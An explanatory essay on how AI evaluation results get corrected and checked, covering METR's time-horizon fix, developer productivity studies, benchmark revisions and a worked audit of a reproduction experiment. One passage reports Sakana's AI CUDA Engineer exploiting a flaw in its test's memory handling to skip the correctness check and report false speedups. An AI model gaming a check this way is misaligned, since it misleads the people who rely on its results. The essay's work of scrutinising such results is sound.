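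METR had also switched from its own evaluation software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. To measure how much each change contributed, it ran a few models in both. o3's horizon was 94 minutes on the old tasks in Vivaria, 116 on the new tasks in Vivaria, and 119 on the new tasks in Inspect, so nearly all of the rise came from the change in tasks.

The switch did affect some results, though. On the old tasks, o3's estimate was lower in Inspect (78 minutes) than in Vivaria, and METR found that o3 and GPT-4o solved significantly more tasks in Vivaria.

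METR points out that the new estimates generally fall within the old intervals. This is less reassuring than it sounds, as METR acknowledges when it discusses the trend. The intervals describe how much a result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, but the two suites share most of their tasks, so the estimates should differ by less than the intervals allow.

METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so version 1.1 measures a slightly different quantity. Anyone comparing models should therefore use one version throughout. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.1 times GPT-5's on the old tasks and 1.5 times on the new ones. Dividing Claude's new value by GPT-5's old one would give 2.3, which neither version supports.

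### The mistake METR fixed in March

On March 3, 2026, METR corrected an error in how it calculated horizons from the scores. The tasks, runs and scores stayed the same. METR explained the error in a post on March 20 (METR, 2026).

METR estimates each model's horizon by fitting a curve that relates the length of a task to the model's chance of solving it:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and h is the model's 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. The slope β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. With a large β, the model solves almost all tasks shorter than h and almost none that are longer.

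The calculation should choose the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely. Until March 3, METR's code instead maximized this:

10 × (weighted log-likelihood) − β²

The log-likelihood measures how well the curve fits the results. The second term penalizes steep curves, so it made every fitted curve a little too flat. Analysts call this kind of penalty regularization and often add one to avoid extreme fits when they have little data. METR calls its use here a mistake and writes that pulling the slope towards zero "was not well motivated".

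A flatter curve changes the horizon because the results mostly tie down one part of the curve. Suppose a strong model solves 80% of one-hour tasks, and there are too few long tasks to show where it starts to fail. If the curve has to pass through that 80% point, the formula gives:

h = 4^(1/β) hours

Lowering β from 0.7 to 0.6 raises the horizon from 7.2 to 10.1 hours, even though the model has solved no additional tasks.

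The same flattening lowers a weak model's horizon. If the model solves 20% of ten-minute tasks, its horizon falls from 1.4 minutes to 1.0. A real fit doesn't have to pass through one exact point, but METR reports that the penalty likewise raised the 50% horizons of strong models and tended to lower those of weak ones. METR fixed the problem by replacing the 10 in the formula with 100,000, which makes the penalty too small to matter.

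#### Before and after for Claude Opus 4.6

METR published a horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 on February 20. Blockchain News (2026), citing METR's post on X, gave the 95% interval as 6 to 98 hours. The fix lowered the estimate by 17%, to 11 hours and 59 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Ajeya Cotra, 2026) gives the new interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Other recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less.

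At a doubling time of 89 days, a 17% drop equals about 25 days of progress. The drop is also small compared with the interval, and some other defensible choices would change the estimate more.

| Change to the analysis | 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None (METR's corrected model) | 11 h 59 min |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as solved | About 9 h |
| Adjust for errors in the estimated task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
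| Use only the tasks that METR has kept private | 7 h 11 min |

Counting the short tasks as solved lowers the model's horizon, even though it adds to the model's successes. A few failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, as the penalty does, and a flatter curve raises a strong model's horizon. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper, which lowers the horizon.

The drop on private tasks comes almost entirely from a few public machine-learning tasks on which Claude Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and METR considers the scores legitimate. The adjustment for task lengths is the least certain, and METR can't rule out that the right correction is zero.

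The correction doesn't overturn the finding that horizons have grown quickly. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. In March she used the corrected 12 hours and still concluded that her forecast was much too low. She also cited Claude Opus 4.6's success on 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, each solved in at least one of six tries. Most of those task lengths are estimates, but the count of successes doesn't depend on the fitted curve. Reporting raw counts with a model-based estimate gives readers evidence they can still use if the model turns out to be wrong.

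### What the update log lets a reader reconstruct

METR keeps its current estimates on the page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which ends with a dated list of updates. The March 3 entry reads, "Corrected a regularization mistake that affected our measurements."

This entry shows when METR made the change and roughly what kind of error it corrected. It doesn't name a model, give an old or new value, or link to the later explanation. Someone who had quoted 14.5 hours couldn't tell from the log whether that number had changed, or in which direction.

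The log has no entry for the January re-measurement, although the page offers both versions under their own names and links to the announcement. The page's FAQ still gives GPT-5's horizon as about 2 hours and 17 minutes, the estimate from the old tasks. METR raised it to 3 hours and 34 minutes in January, and the March fix would have changed it again.

METR's March 20 post contains the formula and a chart of every model's horizon before and after the fix. METR also publishes its data and code, so a reader with time and some programming skill can change the 100,000 back to 10 and recalculate the old values. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) links to a thread on X about the correction.

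METR was open about the mistake, but it put the parts of its correction in different places. A journalist who checks only the log would learn almost nothing about the correction, though an analyst who reads all the parts can reconstruct almost everything. METR could have prevented most of this problem by including two numbers and a link in the March entry.

### The study that found AI slowed developers down

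A published result can also need revision because the world has changed. METR's study of AI and programming, for example, needed a change of scope rather than a new number.

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bug reports and feature requests, and the team then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Because the developers defined the tasks before the random assignment, they couldn't choose easier ones for AI. When they could use AI, they mostly chose the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

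The team measured the change in completion time:

S = (expected time with AI allowed) / (expected time with AI not allowed) − 1

A value of −0.5 would mean that tasks took half as long with AI. Before the results were known, developers and outside experts predicted that AI would save a lot of time, and the developers still believed it had after they finished.

| Source | Change in completion time with AI |
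|---|---|
| Forecast by economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' own estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% (95% interval +2% to +39%) |

To explain the unexpected slowdown, the team labeled 143 hours of screen recordings and examined 21 possible causes, including features of the experiment itself. It found evidence that 5 contributed and that 6 didn't, and couldn't tell for the other 10.

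Becker and colleagues wrote that their results don't imply that AI is useless in other settings, or that future models wouldn't speed up the same developers. The interval also matters, since its lower end is close to no effect. The most secure finding may be the gap between how developers believed AI affected their speed and the measured effect.

#### The follow-up

METR began a new experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) published the results on February 24, 2026, and warned that they were an unreliable guide to the current effect of AI.

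For the 10 returning developers, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero change.

METR worried most about the developers and tasks missing from the study. More developers now refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

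Random assignment can't correct for tasks that never enter the experiment. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks of equal length, and AI saves 10% of the time on 80 of them and 60% on the other 20. The average saving is 20%. If the developer holds back the 20 tasks where AI helps most, the experiment will measure a saving of only 10%.

Timekeeping had also become harder because some developers worked on something else while an agent ran and couldn't easily say how long a task had taken. Some developers left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI, and one completed none of those tasks.

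An outside analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimated what the result might have been with the missing tasks and developers included. One version gave a 20% speedup. The analyst deliberately chose assumptions that favored high speedups and warned readers not to treat the figure as a best guess. It indicates only how much the selection problem could have lowered the measured speedup.

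#### How the conclusion changed

METR now thinks AI likely speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025. It bases this partly on conversations with participants and accurately calls its data "only very weak evidence for the size of this increase".

Its *Progress Report*, which covers December 2025 to February 2026, is less carefully worded. It says the new data suggest that recent models "cause material acceleration". The report then describes the selection problem, but a reader who stops after the first sentence will think that METR has measured a speedup. Neither interval supports that, and the selection problem is only a reason to expect a larger effect.

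The original estimate still describes 16 experienced developers with the tools of early 2025, so it doesn't need correcting. The general claim many people drew from it, that AI slows programmers down, no longer holds. A good notice on the 2025 paper would keep the 19% estimate, add the dates of the tools to the claim, and link to the follow-up.

### Faulty tests and revised benchmarks

A faulty test can leave a claim without support. In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an agent that writes kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on Nvidia's chips. Sakana claimed the agent's kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as common operations in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library.

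Within about a day, people who tried the published code reported on X that some of the kernels gave wrong answers and that one supposedly very fast kernel was slower than the standard version. Sakana then explained publicly that the agent had found a flaw in how the test handled memory, which let it avoid the check for correct answers. Sakana repaired the test and announced it would revise the paper.

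Sakana's reported speedups and its explanation for them were both wrong, because the agent had exploited a flaw in the test instead of writing faster code. Adjusting the figures wouldn't have corrected the claim, so Sakana had to test the kernels again and withdraw the results that failed. People found the error quickly because Sakana had released the code and a hundredfold speedup was surprising enough that they wanted to check it.

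Benchmark owners more often revise a test that has real but limited faults. The old scores are then outdated but not baseless, and the main question is which comparisons are still valid.

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 and revised the scores in April in a new version of its technical paper. In the March version, the best model was Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, with 0.37%. In the April version, it was Claude Opus 4.6, with 0.50%. The revision changed which model led. Both versions still support the finding that the best models solved almost nothing, while people can solve all of the games.

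On June 12, 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, its set of difficult mathematics problems. According to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the revision addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Tier 4, the hardest part, started with 50 problems in July 2025, so its errors went uncorrected for about eleven months. The new version of Tier 4 has 43 problems.

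A model that had solved ten problems, all still in the set, would go from 20% to 23% without getting any better. Epoch AI helps prevent this confusion by putting the version in the benchmark's name. Its page *Claude Opus 4.6* lists the model's score under "FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)", so a reader who copies the label also copies the version.

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped relying on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified after its own audit found faulty tasks, and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer set of software tasks for agents, instead. Later that year, it withdrew that recommendation too. When a recommendation is withdrawn, readers learn that they shouldn't rely on the benchmark, but they don't get corrected scores. The old scores all remain available, and readers have to decide what to do with them.

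When a revision like this corrects only the grading, teams that saved their agents' outputs can grade them again without paying for new runs. If it corrects the task instructions, teams have to run the agents again, because the earlier runs were attempts at a different problem.

### How a journal marks doubt

A journal can retract a paper or publish a correction once it knows what went wrong. While it is still investigating, it can publish an expression of concern to warn readers about a possible problem without deciding whether the findings are valid.

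In 2026, *Science* flagged a well-known study of chatbots and conspiracy theories by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand. The study, published in September 2024, found that talking to a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average. It had been cited 192 times, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

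*Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, a news release by Phelan, contains the text of the notice. The article's authors learned that other people had trouble reproducing some of the paper's values from the public data. They investigated and found that the rules for excluding participants differed between the paper and the published analysis code, and that an error in merging code had added extra rows to the public dataset. They told *Science* and sent it a corrected analysis.

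The notice states the two faults as facts but attributes to the authors the claim that the corrected results match the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. It adds that *Science* is still evaluating the corrected results. Readers can tell that some details in the paper are wrong, and that the main finding is under review but nobody has shown it to be false.

Costello was firmer, telling Retraction Watch that "none of the findings or conclusions will change". He may well be right, but he said this before the journal had finished checking. Brendan Nyhan, a Dartmouth political scientist who wasn't an author, provides better support for the main finding. He says he and his students reproduced the results in two independent experiments. New experiments can support the general effect even if the original dataset has errors, but they can't show which numbers in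 the 2024 paper are correct.

Nyhan also suggested that journals rerun the full analysis from the authors' data and code before they accept a paper. That would probably have caught the mismatch between the paper and the code. The faults remained for more than a year in one of the world's most closely read journals.

Reports on AI agents often aren't published in a journal, so the team has to publish its own warning. If the memory team hears about a possible error in the grader and needs two weeks to recheck the runs, it can add a dated note the same day: "A reader has reported that the grader may reject correct answers on three tasks. We are rechecking all 100 runs. Until then, the success rates are provisional."

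### Whether corrections reach the people who repeat the claim

The evidence consists of individual cases, and most of them are discouraging. On April 2, 2026, a month after METR's fix, Griffin (2026) still gave the model's horizon as "nearly 15 hours" in *Claude Opus 4.6 gets closer to automating an entire day*. He also made a larger error that correcting the number would not have fixed. He wrote that the model can "reliably" complete tasks of that length, but the horizon is defined by success half the time.

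The follow-up on developers had similar trouble. *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026), a blog post from April, responds to people who claimed that METR had found an 18% productivity boost. They had quoted the estimate for ten returning developers without its confidence interval or METR's warning about the data. In Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* (2026), a blogger recalled seeing the original study "all over the place" but had only just come across the February update.

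Retraction is the strongest correction a journal can make, but it doesn't stop people from using a paper. *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax* (McIntosh and Agrawal, 2026) describes a study of soy labels and taste by the food researcher Brian Wansink, which the journal retracted in April 2017. Of the study's 94 citations, 19 came after the retraction. Some of those may discuss the retraction, so at most 19 relied on the study without knowing it had been retracted.

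McIntosh and Agrawal also asked ChatGPT for trustworthy research on the topic. It recommended the paper as the most directly relevant study without mentioning its retraction. That was one question to one chatbot, but a failure like this is hard to notice because it leaves no citation to count.

These cases don't show how often corrections fail to reach readers, but they suggest where a team should put its effort. A note at the top of the original page reaches people who follow an old link, while a separate blog post reaches mainly those who already follow the team. The team can also write to anyone who republishes its figures. For example, the time horizons in Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* come directly from METR's analysis, so correcting them there can reach many readers who never visit METR's site.

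### A model entry for a revision record

A revision record is a dated public list of what changed in a report, why, and which conclusions are affected. An entry for METR's March fix could look like this. The old interval comes from Blockchain News, and the rest comes from information METR and its staff have published.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date of the change | March 3, 2026 |
| Claim affected | The 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, published on February 20, 2026 |
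| Kind of change | Number. The tasks, runs and scores are the same. |
| What was wrong | The calculation penalized steep curves, which made every fitted curve too flat. |
| Old value | About 14.5 hours (95% interval 6 to 98 hours) |
| New value | 11 hours 59 minutes (95% interval 5.3 to 66 hours) |
| Other results affected | The 50% horizons of recent models fall by up to 20%, with smaller changes for earlier models. The 80% horizons generally rise. |
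| Conclusions that survive | As of March 20, Claude Opus 4.6 still has the longest 50% horizon that METR has measured. The estimate is still very uncertain. |
| Conclusions that change | "Nearly 15 hours" is no longer METR's estimate. |
| Still to check | The doubling times published on January 29 come from the old calculation. |
| Old version | Available by setting the constant in the public code back to 10 |
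| Explanation | METR's post of March 20, 2026 |
| Who found the fault | To be filled in by METR |

People who use the 89-day doubling time need the row for results still to check. The fix lowered the newest models' horizons the most, so the corrected doubling time is probably a little longer. The row is easy to leave out because it shows that the correction is incomplete.

If the team later finds that the correction was wrong, it should add a new entry and leave the old one unchanged. Someone who quoted the report in April can then look up the wording at that time.

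## Checking someone else's report

Claude Opus 4.5's CORE-Bench score rose from 42% to 95% after an outsider, Nicholas Carlini, checked it. The benchmark team spent three days validating his results before announcing the change, according to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a post by one of the benchmark's authors. Few readers can spend three days checking a report, but the simplest checks take minutes.

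### A procedure in order of cost

1. Find the central claim. It is usually the sentence in the abstract that a news article would repeat.
2. Identify its kind. A success rate, a difference between conditions and an explanation each need different evidence.
3. Locate the table, calculation or transcript that supports it. If the number in the abstract appears nowhere in the results, ask the authors where it comes from.
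4. Compare the registration with the paper. Look for a primary outcome that changed or a condition that disappeared.
5. Compare versions. Read the central claim in each one and note any change in number, scope, explanation or certainty.
6. Count runs and exclusions. Work out from the design how many runs there should be, then add up the runs in the results.
7. Recompute one interval, preferably the one for the central claim.
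8. Read a sample of transcripts, drawn at random from the successes and failures in every condition.

The first three steps take a few minutes, the next four perhaps an afternoon, and the last can take days. Step 3 is far enough for someone who only wants to mention a result in passing, but anyone who will spend money or release a product because of it should continue unless a step shows that the claim can't support the decision.

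Transcripts come last because reading them takes a lot of work, but they can reveal faults that no table shows. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) analyzed logs from CORE-Bench Hard and found 31 tasks with errors or shortcuts. One task asked for the label of the blue line in a plot. An agent could guess the answer without reproducing anything, because the plotting software assigns colors in a fixed order.

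### The VERSIO-AI checklist

Readers also need to know exactly what the team tested. Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI v1.2, a 13-item reporting checklist for studies that test a named language model on an applied task. Authors can use it alone or with existing medical standards such as CONSORT-AI.

Three items, the "Core 3", apply most widely. For item 1, authors report the exact model version. For item 5, they state which level of AI capability their claim is about, which should match the model they tested. For item 7, they state whether the model used its reasoning mode, if it has one. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that most papers could cover all three in about two sentences. The memory team could write: "We tested model-x-2026-08-01 with reasoning set to high. Our claims concern this model in our scaffold, not the developer's larger models."

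The wider checklist is based on the settings that the two researchers tracked in their audit, including tools, scaffold, prompts and sampling. A reader should be able to find out which tools an agent had, which version of the scaffold ran it, what limits applied and when the runs took place.

Many papers leave these details out. Among papers in the audit that tested a model with a reasoning mode, 21.2% reported in the full text whether it was on, and only 2.2% did so in the abstract. The evaluation date appeared in 28% of medical papers but 5% of coding papers. Reporting has improved slightly, as the share of papers that reported every applicable setting rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in 2026.

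The VERSIO-AI checklist is still a draft. Gringras and Salahshoor opened it to comments for 60 days and expect to change item 5 and item 12, which covers sampling. They haven't tested whether it improves papers, so for now it is best treated as a list of good questions.

#### What a complete checklist can miss

Suppose two teams run the memory experiment and fill in the checklist identically, but one team wrote a single set of instructions for the tool, while the other tried eight on the same 50 tasks and reported the best. The second team's result is more likely to be luck.

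Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that a checklist can assess only what authors reported. It also can't show whether the grader works or whether the model named in the paper is the one that ran.

A reader can look for undisclosed trials in a few ways. A registration may list the pilots. Run numbers in the public logs may skip from 12 to 31, or the first log may date from weeks after the first mention of the project. Each of these is a reason to ask about missing trials, but not proof of them, since a server crash can also leave a gap in the numbering. If a team deleted the failed attempts and renumbered the rest, an outsider will probably never know.

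### A worked check of a factor of two

The abstract of *Life After Benchmark Saturation* reports a "statistically significant speedup by about a factor of two" when people worked with an agent to reproduce published results. It describes the speedup as "likely underestimated" because one-fifth of the attempts without an agent reached the time limit.

This claim is about the difference between working with an agent and working by hand. Five of the paper's authors acted as evaluators and tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 papers, half in machine learning and half in the social sciences. The team randomly assigned each evaluator five papers to attempt with an agent and five by hand, with a limit of three hours per session. In the manual sessions, evaluators could search the web but couldn't use generative AI. Because the assignment was random, the experiment can support a causal claim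 about these evaluators and papers.

The results section gives the supporting number, an estimate that manual sessions lasted 2.11 times as long as sessions with the agent. The model behind it, which is in an appendix, compares the logarithms of the session lengths and adjusts for the paper and the evaluator, so that a difficult paper or a slow evaluator doesn't distort the comparison.

#### Plan, versions and settings

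The paper describes the design in detail but mentions no preregistration, so a reader can't tell whether the team chose this model before seeing the session lengths. An account of the pilot runs mentioned in the evaluators' instructions would also help. Neither gap seems likely to explain the result, because the p-value of 0.00176 would stay below 0.05 even after a Bonferroni correction for 28 analyses.

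The machine-learning conference ICML has its own version of the abstract of *Life After Benchmark Saturation*. It gives the same factor of two but doesn't include the comment on its direction, "likely underestimated". Without knowing which abstract the team wrote first, a reader can't tell whether they added the phrase or removed it.

The five settings from the checklist section give a mixed picture.

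| Setting | What the paper supplies for this experiment | What is missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | GPT-5.4 | The questionnaire calls it "gpt-5.4-codex", and there is no dated identifier |
| Evaluation date | The evaluators recorded a date for every session | The paper doesn't list the dates |
| Reasoning mode | Extra high | Nothing |
| Tools | A terminal in a standard environment, where the agent ran code without asking for approval | Nothing that would affect the claim |
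| Scaffold | Codex CLI, with the full prompt | The version of Codex CLI |

The missing scaffold version could matter to anyone repeating the experiment. In the same paper's benchmark tests, GPT-5.1 scored about 40% higher with one version of Codex CLI than with a later one.

#### Counting the sessions

Five evaluators with ten papers each should produce 50 sessions, 25 in each condition. The outcomes table accounts for all 50 and lists failures at the time limit in a separate row.

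| Outcome | With the agent | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with the published value | 15 | 11 |
| Within the tolerance interval | 3 | 4 |
| Failed at the three-hour limit | 0 | 5 |
| Failed for another reason | 7 | 5 |

So the factor of two describes the length of all sessions, including failed ones, and not the time people needed to reproduce a result. An agent that quickly produced the wrong value would count as fast. The table gives little sign that the agent's speed made success less likely, since 18 of 25 sessions with the agent matched the paper (72%), compared with 15 of the 20 manual sessions that ended before the limit (75%). A reader with the data could settle this by repeating the analysis on papers where both conditions produced a match.

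The number of obstacles that the agent met also differs between the main text (114) and an appendix (122). The smaller number may cover only the runs that the agent completed alone. Neither number affects the speedup.

#### Recomputing the interval

The paper gives a coefficient of 0.7485 for manual work with a standard error of 0.0919, but no interval. The coefficient is a difference between logarithms, so the reader has to convert it to a ratio.

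Ratio = e^0.7485 ≈ 2.11

With only five evaluators, the usual multiplier of 1.96 would make the interval too narrow. The paper gives 3.7 degrees of freedom, for which the multiplier is about 2.87.

Interval = e^(0.7485 ± 2.87 × 0.0919), or about 1.6 to 2.8

"About a factor of two" is a fair summary of that range. The interval is well above 1, the ratio that would mean no difference. Using 1.96 would have given an interval of 1.8 to 2.5.

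#### Whether the speedup is underestimated

Five manual sessions reached the three-hour limit, and the team recorded them as three hours long, although finishing would have taken longer. No session with the agent reached the limit. Taken alone, recording the manual sessions this way makes the estimate too low. If each of the five had taken six hours, the ratio would be roughly 2.4 instead of 2.11.

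Other features of the experiment could push the estimate the other way. The team acknowledges that the evaluators knew which condition they were in and, as coauthors, may have had a result in mind. Evaluators also adjusted the logged times by hand, subtracting breaks and adding time for any analysis they did afterwards. The instructions don't specify whether to subtract a lunch break during which the agent kept working. If someone did, the session would look shorter than it was.

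A bias that made manual sessions look 15% longer relative to sessions with the agent would explain the rise in speedup from 2.11 to 2.4. To explain the whole speedup, the bias would have to double their apparent length, which is hard to believe.

"Likely underestimated" therefore fits what the time limit did, and the abstract names the time limit as the reason. A reader could still take the phrase as a verdict on every source of error. The appendix is more exact, since it calls the estimate conservative "in that regard". A version with the interval might read:

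In a randomized experiment, five of the study's authors evaluated 20 papers. Manual sessions lasted about 2.1 times as long as sessions with an agent (95% interval 1.6 to 2.8). Only manual sessions reached the three-hour limit, so the limit probably lowered this estimate.

The claim's scope needs more care than its number. The abstract refers to "real-world" tasks, but the team chose papers with available data and Python or R code that it expected to run in under 45 minutes. The machine-learning papers had all won awards. The limitations section covers all of this, and the abstract calls the experiment "small-scale". Citing the result as evidence that agents double the speed of research would go beyond what the paper claims.

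OpenAI supplied credits for the experiment, which tested OpenAI's own agent. The team discloses this too.

#### What to look for in the logs

The team recorded both kinds of session and published the logs, so an outsider can do the last step. A sensible sample would include all five manual sessions that reached the limit and a few random sessions from each condition. The outsider can then compare each session's timestamps with its reported duration and look for breaks.

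In one session, the agent estimated that training 40 models from scratch would take more than ten days, and the evaluator agreed to use models that the original authors had already trained. If the person who attempted the same paper by hand didn't use those models, the two sessions involved different amounts of work.

### People and software as checkers

Software can do some of these steps faster than a person. The system that James and colleagues built to score overstatement first has to find a paper's claims and the evidence for each. In manual spot checks, its language models were correct on more than 98% of 200 sentences when identifying claims, and on more than 91% of 100 pairs when matching claims with evidence. At 91% accuracy, if a claim has five relevant passages and the errors are independent, the software will judge all five correctly only about 62% of the time.

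Its limited agreement with human raters suggests that it is weaker at judging whether a claim goes too far. It also uses only evidence from the same paper, so a report with invented data and careful wording would get a good score.

Gringras and Salahshoor offer a web tool, FRONTIERLAG, that accepts a paper's identifier. For papers in their audit, it shows how far the tested model was behind the leading models and whether the abstract drew a conclusion about AI in general. The DeepSeek model that labeled the audit's abstracts made the second judgment. Given that model's error rates in the hand-coded sample, roughly 94% of the abstracts flagged as drawing a general conclusion would actually draw one, but so would nearly a quarter of the unflagged abstracts.

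Human checkers make errors too, but studies usually measure only how often they agree with each other. No study described here had people and software check the same set of reports against a known answer, so there is no fair comparison of human and software error rates.

In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, the evaluators reported 30 substantive obstacles across 25 sessions with the agent. A log review assisted by GPT-5.4, the same model that had done the work, found 122 in the same sessions. Much of the difference probably comes from definitions, because the log review also counted brief obstacles and the questionnaire had room for only nine per session. Anyone who quotes either number should say who counted the obstacles and by what rule.

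For a single report, it makes sense to let software find the claims and the passages that might support them, and then to read those passages yourself. Adding up a table of 50 sessions takes less time than checking whether a language model added it up correctly.

### When transcripts or prompts are withheld

Companies sometimes withhold prompts to protect a product, or transcripts because they contain a working cyberattack. Academics also withhold evidence, as Kirgis and colleagues did with the detailed logs for the alarm paper. Withholding evidence isn't a sign that the result is wrong, but it limits what a reader can say. A reader can safely say "The company reports that the agent solved 31 of 50 tasks", but leaving out "the company reports" requires trusting the company.

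How much this matters depends on the kind of claim.

| What is withheld | What a reader can still conclude | What remains unverified |
|---|---|---|
| All transcripts | The team reports this success rate, and its arithmetic is consistent | Whether the agent solved the tasks honestly, and why it failed |
| All but a few chosen transcripts | The behavior occurred at least once, if the excerpts are genuine and complete | How often it occurs |
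| The prompts | The agent behaved this way under some instructions | Whether the instructions asked for the behavior |
| The number of excluded runs | The rate among the runs that the team kept | The rate among all runs |

Leaving prompts out of a report especially weakens its claims about motives, because readers can't rule out a hint from a researcher, like the one in the story of GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker.

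To calculate the lowest and highest possible success rates, a reader needs to know how many runs a team excluded. Suppose the memory team reports 31 successes in 50 runs with the tool and mentions ten further runs that it can't discuss. The success rate across all 60 runs is then somewhere between 52% (31 out of 60, if all ten failed) and 68% (41 out of 60, if all ten succeeded).

The stated reason for withholding details may not justify withholding all of them. A working attack is a good reason to remove commands from a transcript, but rarely a good reason to hide the number of runs, the scoring rule, the exclusions or the model version, because these seldom help an attacker.

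A team that hasn't released its logs can offer partial substitutes. An outside group can read all the transcripts, or a random sample that it draws itself, and publish its own conclusions. The group then needs to disclose whether the company could change or block the text, as METR did for its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. The team can also publish a hash of the log files on the day of the report. If it releases the logs years later, anyone can use the hash to check that the files haven't changed, but not that they were complete.

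People sometimes have to act on a report before they can check the evidence for it. A hospital might delay using an agent because of a reported failure that nobody outside the company can check, since waiting would do little harm. But it should want evidence beyond the company's own statement before relying on a reported success.
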